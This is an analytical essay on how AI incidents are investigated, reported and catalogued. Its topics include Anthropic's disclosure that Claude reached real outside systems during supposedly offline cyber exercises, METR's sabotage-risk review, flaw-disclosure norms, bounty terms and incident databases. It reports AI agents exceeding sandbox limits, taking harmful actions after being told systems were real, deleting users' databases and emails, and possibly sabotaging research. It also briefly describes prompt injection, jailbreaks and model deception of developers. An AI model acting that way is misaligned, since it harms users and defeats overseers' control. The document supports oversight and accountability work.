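Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, notes that OpenAI defined the period under examination. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own response, the most embarrassing part for the company. OpenAI's account of that response is fairly damaging. An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. These details are more believable because OpenAI published them itself, but readers have only the company's word that the list is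 complete.

### How Anthropic missed an incident

Anthropic's review of its own tests shows how an honest search can fail. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Robinson (2026) reports that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found that this happened in six of them, across three incidents.

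In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, Anthropic's staff discovered a set of runs with internet access that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had used an AI agent to find runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have got online. But the incidents happened because people were wrong about which machines were online, so a search based on what they believed was likely to have gaps. Preparing the records for an outsider exposed this gap without METR's investigators having to read anything.

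Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Ecologists have a way to estimate what two searches have both missed. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the first search finds $n_1$ cases, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ cases appear in both, the estimated total is

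$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Here the formula gives 3 × 4 / 3, or four incidents, which suggests that none are left. However, it assumes that the searches were independent, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second one, so finding them again is also a weak test. A search that caught only three-quarters of such incidents would still have a 32% chance of catching all four. It would be more convincing if someone outside the search team had planted records of several kinds of simulated incidents and reported how many the search found.

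A second set of records could also help, as it did in the Hugging Face case. But according to Robinson, neither of the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by early August had noticed the intrusion. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on Anthropic's own search.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude "said it believed". When its researchers restarted the model Mythos 5 partway through the run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has published the whole transcript of the Mythos 5 run, one of seven runs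 across the four incidents, so outsiders can judge that run.

### Conclusions that rest on unpublished evidence

Reviewers often see material they can't publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows one way to handle this. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carrying out sabotage that would contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR read the full report and an internal critique of it, interviewed employees, and asked for more evidence on several points.

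METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on something readers couldn't see. For example, when it agreed that the risk was also low for Opus 4.1, it said it was relying on redacted information. It had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its judgement would depend on. It couldn't publish the answers, but it published the questions, so readers can see what METR thought it needed to ask.

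Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from its report. METR considered how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced commercial secrecy fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. When METR said some of the hidden material was important for comparing Opus 4 with its predecessor and with Opus 4.1, Anthropic added a partial description.

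The reviewers' influence shows in the number of problems they listed. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of the final issues were new, so the drop doesn't equal the number that Anthropic fixed. METR still thought Opus 4 could be doing some misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, but it considered this unlikely and accepted the overall conclusion.

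Marking a conclusion in this way shows readers where they have to trust METR because they can't check the conclusion themselves, much as a court may have to trust an expert who has examined something the jury can't. In the Hugging Face report, METR also wrote "OpenAI stated" before claims it had heard but not verified, and it put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets so that nobody would mistake it for a quotation. These conventions take almost no effort, and providers could use them in their own reports.

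### Embedded evaluators

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to rely on whatever the provider kept and noticed. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. An evaluator already working there could choose records at random before anyone knows which will be embarrassing.

The clearest sign of progress is Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms give METR more time and a wider scope than it had at OpenAI. But the investigation still covers incidents that Anthropic had already found, and METR has a fixed term rather than a permanent role. Neither company appears to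 have published findings from a permanently embedded evaluator.

In the sabotage dispute of late November, Guillaume Verdon asked for third-party evidence. An embedded evaluator could have supplied it by comparing a random sample of machine-learning sessions with sessions from other kinds of programming, within whatever limits customers' privacy requires.

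## Publishing evidence about commercial models

Most people who find a fault in a commercial model never see the provider's records, so they have to decide what to do with their own. They usually either email the developer and hear nothing more, or shame the company on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, complains there that neither approach makes sure anyone fixes the problem. Outsiders also have little to check, because they can't read the email and the post tends to leave out the details they would need.

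### The flaw report form

In 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, modelled on the reports that security researchers send to software companies. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list its main contents: the system and times involved, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, any policy it violates, and tags that help the provider decide what to fix first. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend reporting how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts.

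The table shows a completed report of an invented failure. Pomelo Desk is not a real product.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System and version | Pomelo Desk 4.1.2, model Pomelo L of 3 June, default settings, memory off |
| Time | First seen 9 June, 10:14 UTC; tests on 10 and 11 June |
| Prompt | "Sort this list by author. Change nothing else," with a file of 40 books (list A, attached) |
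| Output | A list of 39 books and the message "All 40 books sorted." One of two books called *Collected Poems* is missing |
| Steps to reproduce | Open a new session, attach list A, send the prompt, count the books |
| How often | 9 of 50 runs with list A; 0 of 50 with list B, which is the same except that no two books share a title |
| Policy violated | The help page promises that sorting never removes entries |
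| Who is affected | Anyone sorting a list in which two entries share a name |
| Not known | Whether the model or the harness drops the book; whether other versions do it |

The comparison with list B makes this report much stronger. If shared titles made no difference, the chance of all nine failures occurring with list A would be only about 0.1%. The reporter has good evidence that shared titles are one cause of the failure, and anyone with the product can repeat the test. The 18% failure rate is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 31%, and it applies only to list A.

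The reporter also quotes the false message without calling it a lie. Any suspicion about motive can go in a separate note, so that a reader who rejects it can still use the rest of the report. Schirano's charge that Claude sabotages AI research "at every stage" contains almost none of the information needed to complete this form. Kozloski's exhibits contain most of it for the skin-tone rule, but not for the IQ model.

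A careful report takes time, and a user who has just lost a folder is unlikely to run a hundred tests. An incomplete form is still useful if reporters leave lines blank when they don't know the answer instead of guessing. For a single event, the most valuable extra detail is probably the session ID.

### Reasons to hold material back

Publishing everything can do harm. A prompt that reliably gets weapons instructions out of a chatbot is as useful to an attacker as to someone checking the report. The reporter can send the prompt privately to the provider or to a checker whom both sides trust, and publish the model's name, the type of request and the success rate. The checker can then say publicly whether the prompt worked. Sometimes the reporter can also publish a demonstration that uses the same trick to get something harmless that the model should refuse to give, such as the ending of a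 film that the system prompt tells it to keep secret. This reason for withholding a prompt applies only to dangerous material. The prompt that led to the loss of a book of poems is safe to publish, as are most prompts in complaints about lost files or bad code.

Transcripts can also expose private information about the user, their colleagues or their employer. Many ChatGPT users learned this by accident in summer 2025, when Fast Company found thousands of shared chats on Google. OpenAI had let people who shared a chat tick a box that made it discoverable by search engines. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, reports that the chats did not directly identify their users, but that some contained details that could help identify them. OpenAI first defended the box's label as "sufficiently clear". It then removed the option, which its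 security chief called a short-lived experiment, and worked to get the chats out of search results.

Other companies had the same problem. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reports that over 4,500 ChatGPT chats and more than 370,000 chats with Grok, xAI's chatbot, became public. Grok's share button carried no warning that this could happen. One chat contained a password, and another gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk, so a shared transcript can contain dangerous material as well as private information.

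A share link is better evidence than a pasted copy, but the user can't redact it. One solution is to give the link to a trusted checker and publish an edited copy. A partial transcript can still prove what it shows if readers know where the gaps are, so the editor should mark every cut and give its length and the reason for it. It also helps to keep the original order and times. Names should be replaced consistently, so that "Colleague A" is the same person throughout, but removing names is often not enough, because a job title and a town may identify someone just as well.

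Companies can redact trade secrets in the same way. Keeper redacted its four exhibits, and Kozloski offered to show the originals over a live screen share, which let him keep the code private without asking for blind trust.

A reporter may also worry that publishing a question will make it useless as a test. Providers train models on text from the web, so the question and its correct answer may end up in the training data. A later model could then answer that question correctly while still having the underlying weakness. The usual precaution is to write a set of similar questions, for example a hundred, and publish only half. If a new model gets 95% of the published questions right and 60% of the others, it was probably trained on the published ones. Researchers at Scale AI did something similar in 2024, when they wrote about a thousand new problems to match a well-known set of school mathematics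 questions. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading ones did about as well on both sets.

Running a test on a commercial model sends the questions to the provider, so even held-back questions don't stay fully secret. A tester can lower the risk by choosing a service that promises not to train on customers' data. Some testers also add a canary, a unique string of characters that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. This works only if developers look for the string.

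### When to tell the provider

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the fault, and then publish. Ninety days is a common limit. The delay protects customers, because attackers could exploit a flaw that was published before the company had fixed it. Providers follow a similar custom when they report flaws themselves. When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, its policy is to respect the other side's disclosure process, with some exceptions.

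After a reporter privately notifies a provider of a failure, the provider can quietly change the product, leaving the reporter unable to show the failure to a sceptic. This problem matters more for AI than for most software. The reporter should therefore save everything and, if possible, have a second person reproduce the failure before notifying the provider. The reporter can also post a hash of the finished report on the day they notify the provider. When the full report comes out, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the reporter wrote it before the provider responded.

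Publishing at once makes sense if users are losing data now and can protect themselves, for instance by making backups. It also makes sense if the evidence is already public. The critics of the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 quoted Anthropic's system card, so notifying the company privately first would have protected nobody. The disadvantage is that readers see the accusation before anyone has checked it, as happened with Kozloski's charge about the IQ model.

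Journalists usually send the company their findings shortly before publication, often a day or a week ahead, and print its answer. This right of reply gives the company a chance to correct mistakes but no power to stop the story. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which follows TechCrunch, reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic said some of the criticism in November 2026 relied on the outdated card for Fable 5. If he was right, waiting a day for the company's reply could have removed that error before it spread.

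Giving the provider a short deadline to reply before publication seems the best default for most complaints about a model's behaviour. The provider may know something that changes the conclusion, and a few days' delay rarely makes a report of unreliable code less useful. Keeping the findings secret for longer needs a specific reason, such as the risk that strangers could copy an attack.

### Where the software model fits

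Coordinated disclosure works well when a fault is a distinct defect, one company can repair it, and attackers would gain from knowing about it. Some AI faults meet all three conditions. For example, a bug that shows one customer another customer's chats is an ordinary security hole, even though the product contains a model.

Prompt injection is a harder case, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and an agent that reads the text follows them. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of such attacks under the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The rule keeps its staff from investigating flukes. However, it excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, even though an attacker who sends twenty emails would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also doesn't specify in the announcement how many trials a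 reporter needs. With twenty trials, at least fifteen would have to succeed to provide good evidence that the true rate was above 50%.

Other behaviour can't be patched in the usual sense. OpenAI says in its security bounty rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it print text memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, ninety days later. A provider can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the memorised text stays in the model, and another prompt may make the model print it.

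If a fault will never be completely repaired, requiring reporters to wait for the provider to fix it would silence them indefinitely. The delay before publication should therefore end on a fixed date. It is meant to give the provider time to add a filter, warn customers or check whether anyone is already using the attack.

Many of the failures users complain about involve no attacker. Knowing that an agent drops books from reading lists, for example, does not help anyone break into a system. Publishing the failure lets customers check their own lists, while keeping it secret mainly protects the provider's reputation.

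The same weakness may appear in several companies' products. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to compute strings of odd characters that made a model comply with requests it should refuse. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. The researchers told the companies before publishing. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a fault in several AI services to report it to each company separately. Separate reports are manageable for three companies but much harder for hundreds of apps built on the same model, and the reporter may not be able to identify the apps' makers.

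Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive one report, pass it to everyone affected and publish it after a delay. They think the centre should also set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time. This would save reporters a lot of work, and a neutral body could set a deadline that the provider doesn't control. But each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and a provider that filters an attack within a week will want publication earlier than one that needs three months. The centre would also have to turn away reports of ordinary bad answers, or it would soon have more than it could read.

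### Terms of service and account bans

Legal obstacles mostly affect people who want to test a product systematically, which is the only way to support a claim about frequency. They rarely affect a user who posts one bad conversation. Longpre and Appel note that providers' terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", which could be read broadly enough to cover research. In 2025 Anthropic's consumer terms barred access by bots or scripts except through its API. A subscriber who wanted to run the same prompt 600 times in the Claude app would have had to type it by hand or use the API, and so test a different system without the app's instructions and memory.

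Providers have legitimate reasons for these rules. Automated traffic costs money, and a competitor could collect answers to train its own model. To the provider, a safety researcher who sends 10,000 strange prompts in a night looks much like such a competitor. The rules become a problem for public evidence when researchers can't find out in advance which of the two the provider will take them for.

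Providers rarely need a court to enforce their terms because they can close a user's account. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said this had happened to researchers at many companies, and that some also worry about losing the chance of a job at one of them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes the effect as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. For example, the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. He and Gary Marcus wrote in January 2024 that Midjourney had banned him after he posted his first results, and again when he opened new accounts to continue.

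A ban can also destroy evidence. A researcher who loses an account may lose the saved chats and share links, and can no longer rerun the test. It is safer to export the data before publishing, and to have a colleague with a separate account repeat the main result.

American criminal law has become somewhat less threatening since 2022, when the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account. It is also unclear whether testing a chatbot for flattery or racial bias counts as *security* research. The bounty platform HackerOne has urged the department to cover AI research explicitly, according to Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. HackerOne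 has a commercial interest in this because it runs reporting programmes for companies.

### What the providers offer

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The largest providers now have more programmes, but most of these cover a narrow set of faults. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to break its safety rules, and a universal jailbreak works across many questions.

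| Programme | Accepted reports | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Technical security faults; tests of the models and problems with the content of replies are excluded | The reporter waits for written notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for harmful biology questions, up to $35,000 | Consent needed, even after a fix |
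| OpenAI's security bounty | Technical security faults, up to $20,000 | OpenAI aims to give permission within 90 days |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information; jailbreaks are excluded | None given in the announcement |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biology, up to $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

The two companies differ most on research into model behaviour. OpenAI excludes problems with model behaviour from its security bounty and directs reports to a separate form, but as of November 2025 its safe harbour covered research on them if researchers followed the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, offers weaker protection. Anthropic invites people to email it about jailbreaks and other safety issues, but its promise not to take legal action covers research that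 follows the policy, and the policy excludes testing the models. Someone who measures how often Claude deletes files can therefore email Anthropic the results but has no clear protection from legal action.

Anthropic also decides alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounties, advises against this. It says both sides should try to agree and, if they can't, refer to the profession's best practices. It also says a company should never withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic does say it will generally presume good faith if people follow its rules. It also supports researchers' right to publish, asks only to coordinate the timing, and promises never to restrict reports about similar faults in other companies' services. But it sets no deadline for the written notice, so a reporter who follows the policy could wait a long time. Its promise of protection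 also mentions only legal action, so Anthropic could close a tester's account without breaking that promise.

The bounties for biology have stricter terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering the jailbreaks they find, the test questions and information about the models. Anthropic may use and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. OpenAI (2026) also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its programme. In July it made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Secrecy about a method of extracting weapons instructions is easy to defend while the method works, but harder afterwards, when the public could learn with little risk how well the safeguards had held up.

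Anyone whose main aim is to inform the public should read these terms before joining. A person who finds a jailbreak on their own and publishes it may get no money and could break the terms of service, but has not signed away the right to describe it. Participants may also be able to negotiate permission to publish a summary.

The best comparison of Google, Meta and Microsoft is *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of the policies of 264 AI companies up to August 2025. It puts all three, along with Anthropic, in a group of nine that actively support AI reports. Google had a separate channel for reporting ways to abuse its products, and it rejected jailbreak reports partly because jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Meta excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", which would rule out many of the rare failures that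 users post about.

HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January 2026. It covers tests of a model's behaviour, unintended outputs and ways round its safety rules, and a company that adopts it gets a badge on its programme page. New programmes include HackerOne's older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so a researcher could have legal protection for work that earns no reward.

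### Whether the programmes change what people report

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies had no channel for reporting faults, and that only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Those that did often excluded the kinds that ordinary users complain about. Hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) was eligible in one of seven mentions, jailbreaks in three of 11, and harmful or insecure output in 10 of 22. Unauthorised access to data was eligible in all nine mentions. Most of the public incidents they examined concerned harmful content, so the programmes are a poor match for the problems that reach the news.

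The companies have a fair reason for some of these exclusions. If a provider paid for every false statement its chatbot made, people would send in millions. Paying for a measured failure rate would avoid this, because a hundred-run test like the one in the invented report takes work and gives the provider information that a single bad answer doesn't.

Research on ordinary software has found that bounties increase the number of faults people report. There is much less evidence that they do so for AI behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, about eleven a month. People use the programme, but the figure doesn't show how many would have reported the faults without a reward, and it excludes reports of bad behaviour by models. No published study appears to have measured whether a safe harbour leads to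 more or better reports about AI systems.

HackerOne could probably find out whether its AI safe harbour leads to more valid reports. Companies adopt it at different times, so HackerOne could compare the change in valid reports after each adoption with the change over the same months at companies that had not adopted it. It would also need to count how many of those reports became public, because a bounty with a strict non-disclosure agreement could bring the provider more reports while leaving everyone else with less evidence.

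## How incident databases decide what to record

A listing in a public incident database usually means only that a report of an AI failure met the database's written rules, although people often read it as confirmation. These rules mostly concern the kind of event and the source of the report. They differ a lot between databases, partly because there is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on one as of July 2025.

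### Three sets of rules

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the rules for the oldest of three often-cited databases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the second, which draws on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have sorted these reports since November 2024. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer catalogue that covers only AI agents.

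| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Actual or plausible harm from AI | Harm, attacks, security flaws and demonstrations involving agents |
| Evidence needed | At least one source that supports the main facts | News articles | A source that the makers have retrieved, and a quotation from it |
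| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | One human curator, with a second person checking |
| Independent check of the facts | Not of every claim | No | Not of every claim |

Editors of the AI Incident Database ask whether a submission describes a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped cause it, whether harm followed or nearly followed, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. They prefer court filings, official findings and company disclosures, but they accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

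Pietro Schirano's charge that Claude sabotages AI research "at every stage" would fail the first question because it doesn't identify a specific event. Keeper's complaint about the lost skin-tone preferences would probably pass all five questions, regardless of intent. Editors also exclude degraded performance and ordinary inconvenience by default, so even the decline in Claude Code that Anthropic admitted in April 2026 might not qualify without evidence of more serious consequences. A failure's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

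Readers can learn more from an entry's wording than from its presence in the database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an accusation, to state an event directly once the company admits it, and to name the court or regulator when there is a formal finding. The number of articles attached to an entry mostly reflects how much coverage the event got.

The OECD's monitor offers fewer such signals. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the articles, but language models write the summaries and can present a newspaper's account as fact. For example, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) states that the agent deleted the data because it had misinterpreted a routine task. The models can also misapply the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. The OECD's *First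 Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) has the label "AI Incident", but the explanation for the label states that no harm occurred.

### What the Agent Incident Registry checked

Kumar and colleagues call their Agent Incident Registry "a verified registry" on its website. According to their paper, they verified each record by retrieving at least one source and copying a passage that establishes the event or the security flaw. This proves that the source made the claim. They did not reproduce the events, and they write that an entry "does not independently confirm every claim in the source".

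Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records in September 2026. They held back another 52 leads, and excluded them from all the statistics, because they could not retrieve a supporting source. Some of those leads may be accurate, since a true report can lose its source when somebody deletes a post.

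They also had to decide whether the AI agent in each event had acted, been the target of an attack, or produced something that a person then acted on. They marked the agent's role as debatable in 113 records. Of the records where they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved real harm, but relabelling the debatable ones could change that figure to anywhere from 27% to 42%. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review doesn't show how often two people working separately would agree.

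The authors declare a conflict of interest, because their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for agents and so benefits if agents look dangerous. In their favour, they separate real harm from demonstrations, which makes the catalogue less alarming. They classed a well-known attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer, although the paper that described the attack called it a "real-world exploit". But they chose what to collect and how to label it, and the corrections process they planned to run independently of their employer was not yet working in September.

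### Why 38% is not a failure rate

A real person or organisation suffered harm in 184 of the 487 records, or 38%. This share of the records is easy to misread as the chance that an agent or a failure causes harm. The table shows where the figure comes from.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempted attacks in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
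| Flaws disclosed to the companies responsible | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

Nearly all the harm is in the first two rows, while researchers' work fills most of the last two. The share of entries with real harm would be 89% if nobody had published the 285 disclosures and demonstrations, and 24% if researchers had published twice as many, with harm just as rare among them. The share can therefore change with how much researchers publish, even if agents behave the same way.

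The total also depends heavily on a few prolific publishers. One website, embracethered.com, is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Each event or campaign counts once, however many people it affected.

Kumar and colleagues say they can't calculate a failure rate because they don't know how many tasks agents attempted. They warn against using the registry to rank companies or estimate risk. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, made a similar point about aviation in an email to Basu, cited in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. He argued that people trust flying more because the government collects accident reports and knows how safe flying is per mile.

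### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wanted to find failures that databases built on news reports miss. They collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a share link.

| Stage | Number | How it got there |
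|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,391,950 | Keyword search |
| "Reports" | 183,420 | A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts |
| "Credible" reports | 895 | Claude Opus 4.6 gave them at least 5 out of 9 |
| "Incidents" | 698 | Software merged similar posts, followed by a review of the larger groups |

The researchers told the first model to keep anything borderline, so the 183,420 "reports" include many posts that don't describe scheming or related behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction. The important decision came at the third stage, where Claude scored the evidence for such behaviour.

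On the nine-point scale, a post scores 0 if it is irrelevant and 1 if it is noise, such as an ordinary error. A claim with no evidence scores 2. Scores of 3 and 4 mean there is some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A post scores 5 if it has clear evidence and innocent explanations are less plausible, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. A 6 requires strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope. Scores from 7 to 9 require verifiable evidence of increasingly serious behaviour.

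Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would remove about three-quarters of them. Only one incident, in which an agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer, scored 8, and none scored 9. The scale combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a complete log of a trivial act of disobedience would get a middling score. A score of 5 therefore does not mean there is roughly a 55% chance that the report is true.

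#### The check on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the researchers compared their scores with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of posts that one rater scored *i* and the other scored *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their scores were unrelated. Squaring the gap between the two scores makes large disagreements count much more than small ones. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

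The two experts' scores had an agreement of 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement of 0.77 with their consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. This doesn't show that Claude judges better than a person, because an average contains less random error than either person's scores alone and is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked Claude because it did best on these same 52 posts, so part of its lead may be luck.

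More seriously, the check can't show how many of the 895 posts were mistakes. If Claude wrongly passed one ordinary post in 400, the 183,420 reports would produce about 459 false ones, or about half of everything it passed. Even if all 52 test posts had been ordinary, the test would have had only about a 12% chance of catching an error that rare. A better check would have experts score a random sample of the 895 without knowing what Claude had decided.

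A smaller problem with the count of 698 is that it treats some posts as separate incidents when they aren't. The software had grouped five posts about Replit, and the review split them into five incidents. But one was a later report of the same database deletion as the first post, another was a follow-up about a wiped codebase that was already on the list, and a third was a round-up of several agents' failures. The deletion also appears to be that of Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, three months before the study period began, which shows that the study dates an incident by when someone posted about it. These errors barely change the total, and the method correctly merged 112 posts about the most famous story into one incident.

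### The rise from 65 to 319 a month

The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same months, posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of 1.7 and negative posts about AI by a factor of 1.3. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect more misbehaviour and not just more talk about it, though they also mention wider use and changes in what people report.

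It helps to write the number of incidents the study finds as a product:

$$N = U \times r \times q \times s$$

*U* is the number of sessions that people run with AI, *r* is the share that go wrong in the relevant way, *q* is the chance that the user posts a transcript on X, and *s* is the chance that the study counts the post. If *U* doubled, *q* rose by half and *s* rose by 63%, *N* would be 4.9 times as large with no change in *r*. These figures are invented, but the study can't rule them out because it measures only *N*.

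Growth in the use of agents could explain much of the increase in reported incidents. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during the five months, and an agent with access to a user's files can do things that a chatbot can't. The number of negative posts about AI is a poor measure of this change, since someone who moves from a chatbot to an agent may complain no more often, but about very different things. If growth in use is the explanation, there really were more incidents, but agents were no more likely to misbehave on a given task.

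Posting habits probably changed too. The matplotlib attack and the story behind the 112 posts, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, spread widely in the last month. People who read such stories learn what to look for and see that others will be interested. Screenshots of agents may also be more informative, because a terminal window shows commands as well as conversation. That would help explain why the share of reports scoring at least 5 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%.

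Mistakes by Claude can't easily explain the whole rise. The number of reports grew only 1.7 times, so even if all 65 incidents in the first month were errors, the same error rate would have produced only about 111 in the last month. Errors could explain the rest only if Claude became less accurate as the posts changed. That is possible, since a coding agent's blunder may look more like disobedience than a chatbot's false statement does, but the researchers did not test accuracy month by month.

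The number of documented failures therefore probably did increase, but the study is weak evidence that agents became more prone to scheme. The researchers concede that their method can't reliably track changes in that tendency. Providers could supply the missing denominator by publishing how many agent sessions they ran each month. The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD reported in an undated note that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

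### When the law requires a report

Public databases include incidents that caused only minor harm, but they require a public source. Laws tend to cover only severe harm or danger, but they allow companies to report before they are sure of the cause.

The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents are one example, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

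- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report any other serious incident. It can file an incomplete report first and add to it later.

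The EU's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems has had little practical effect so far. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its requirements for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2025 to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights. The second is death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke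 this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

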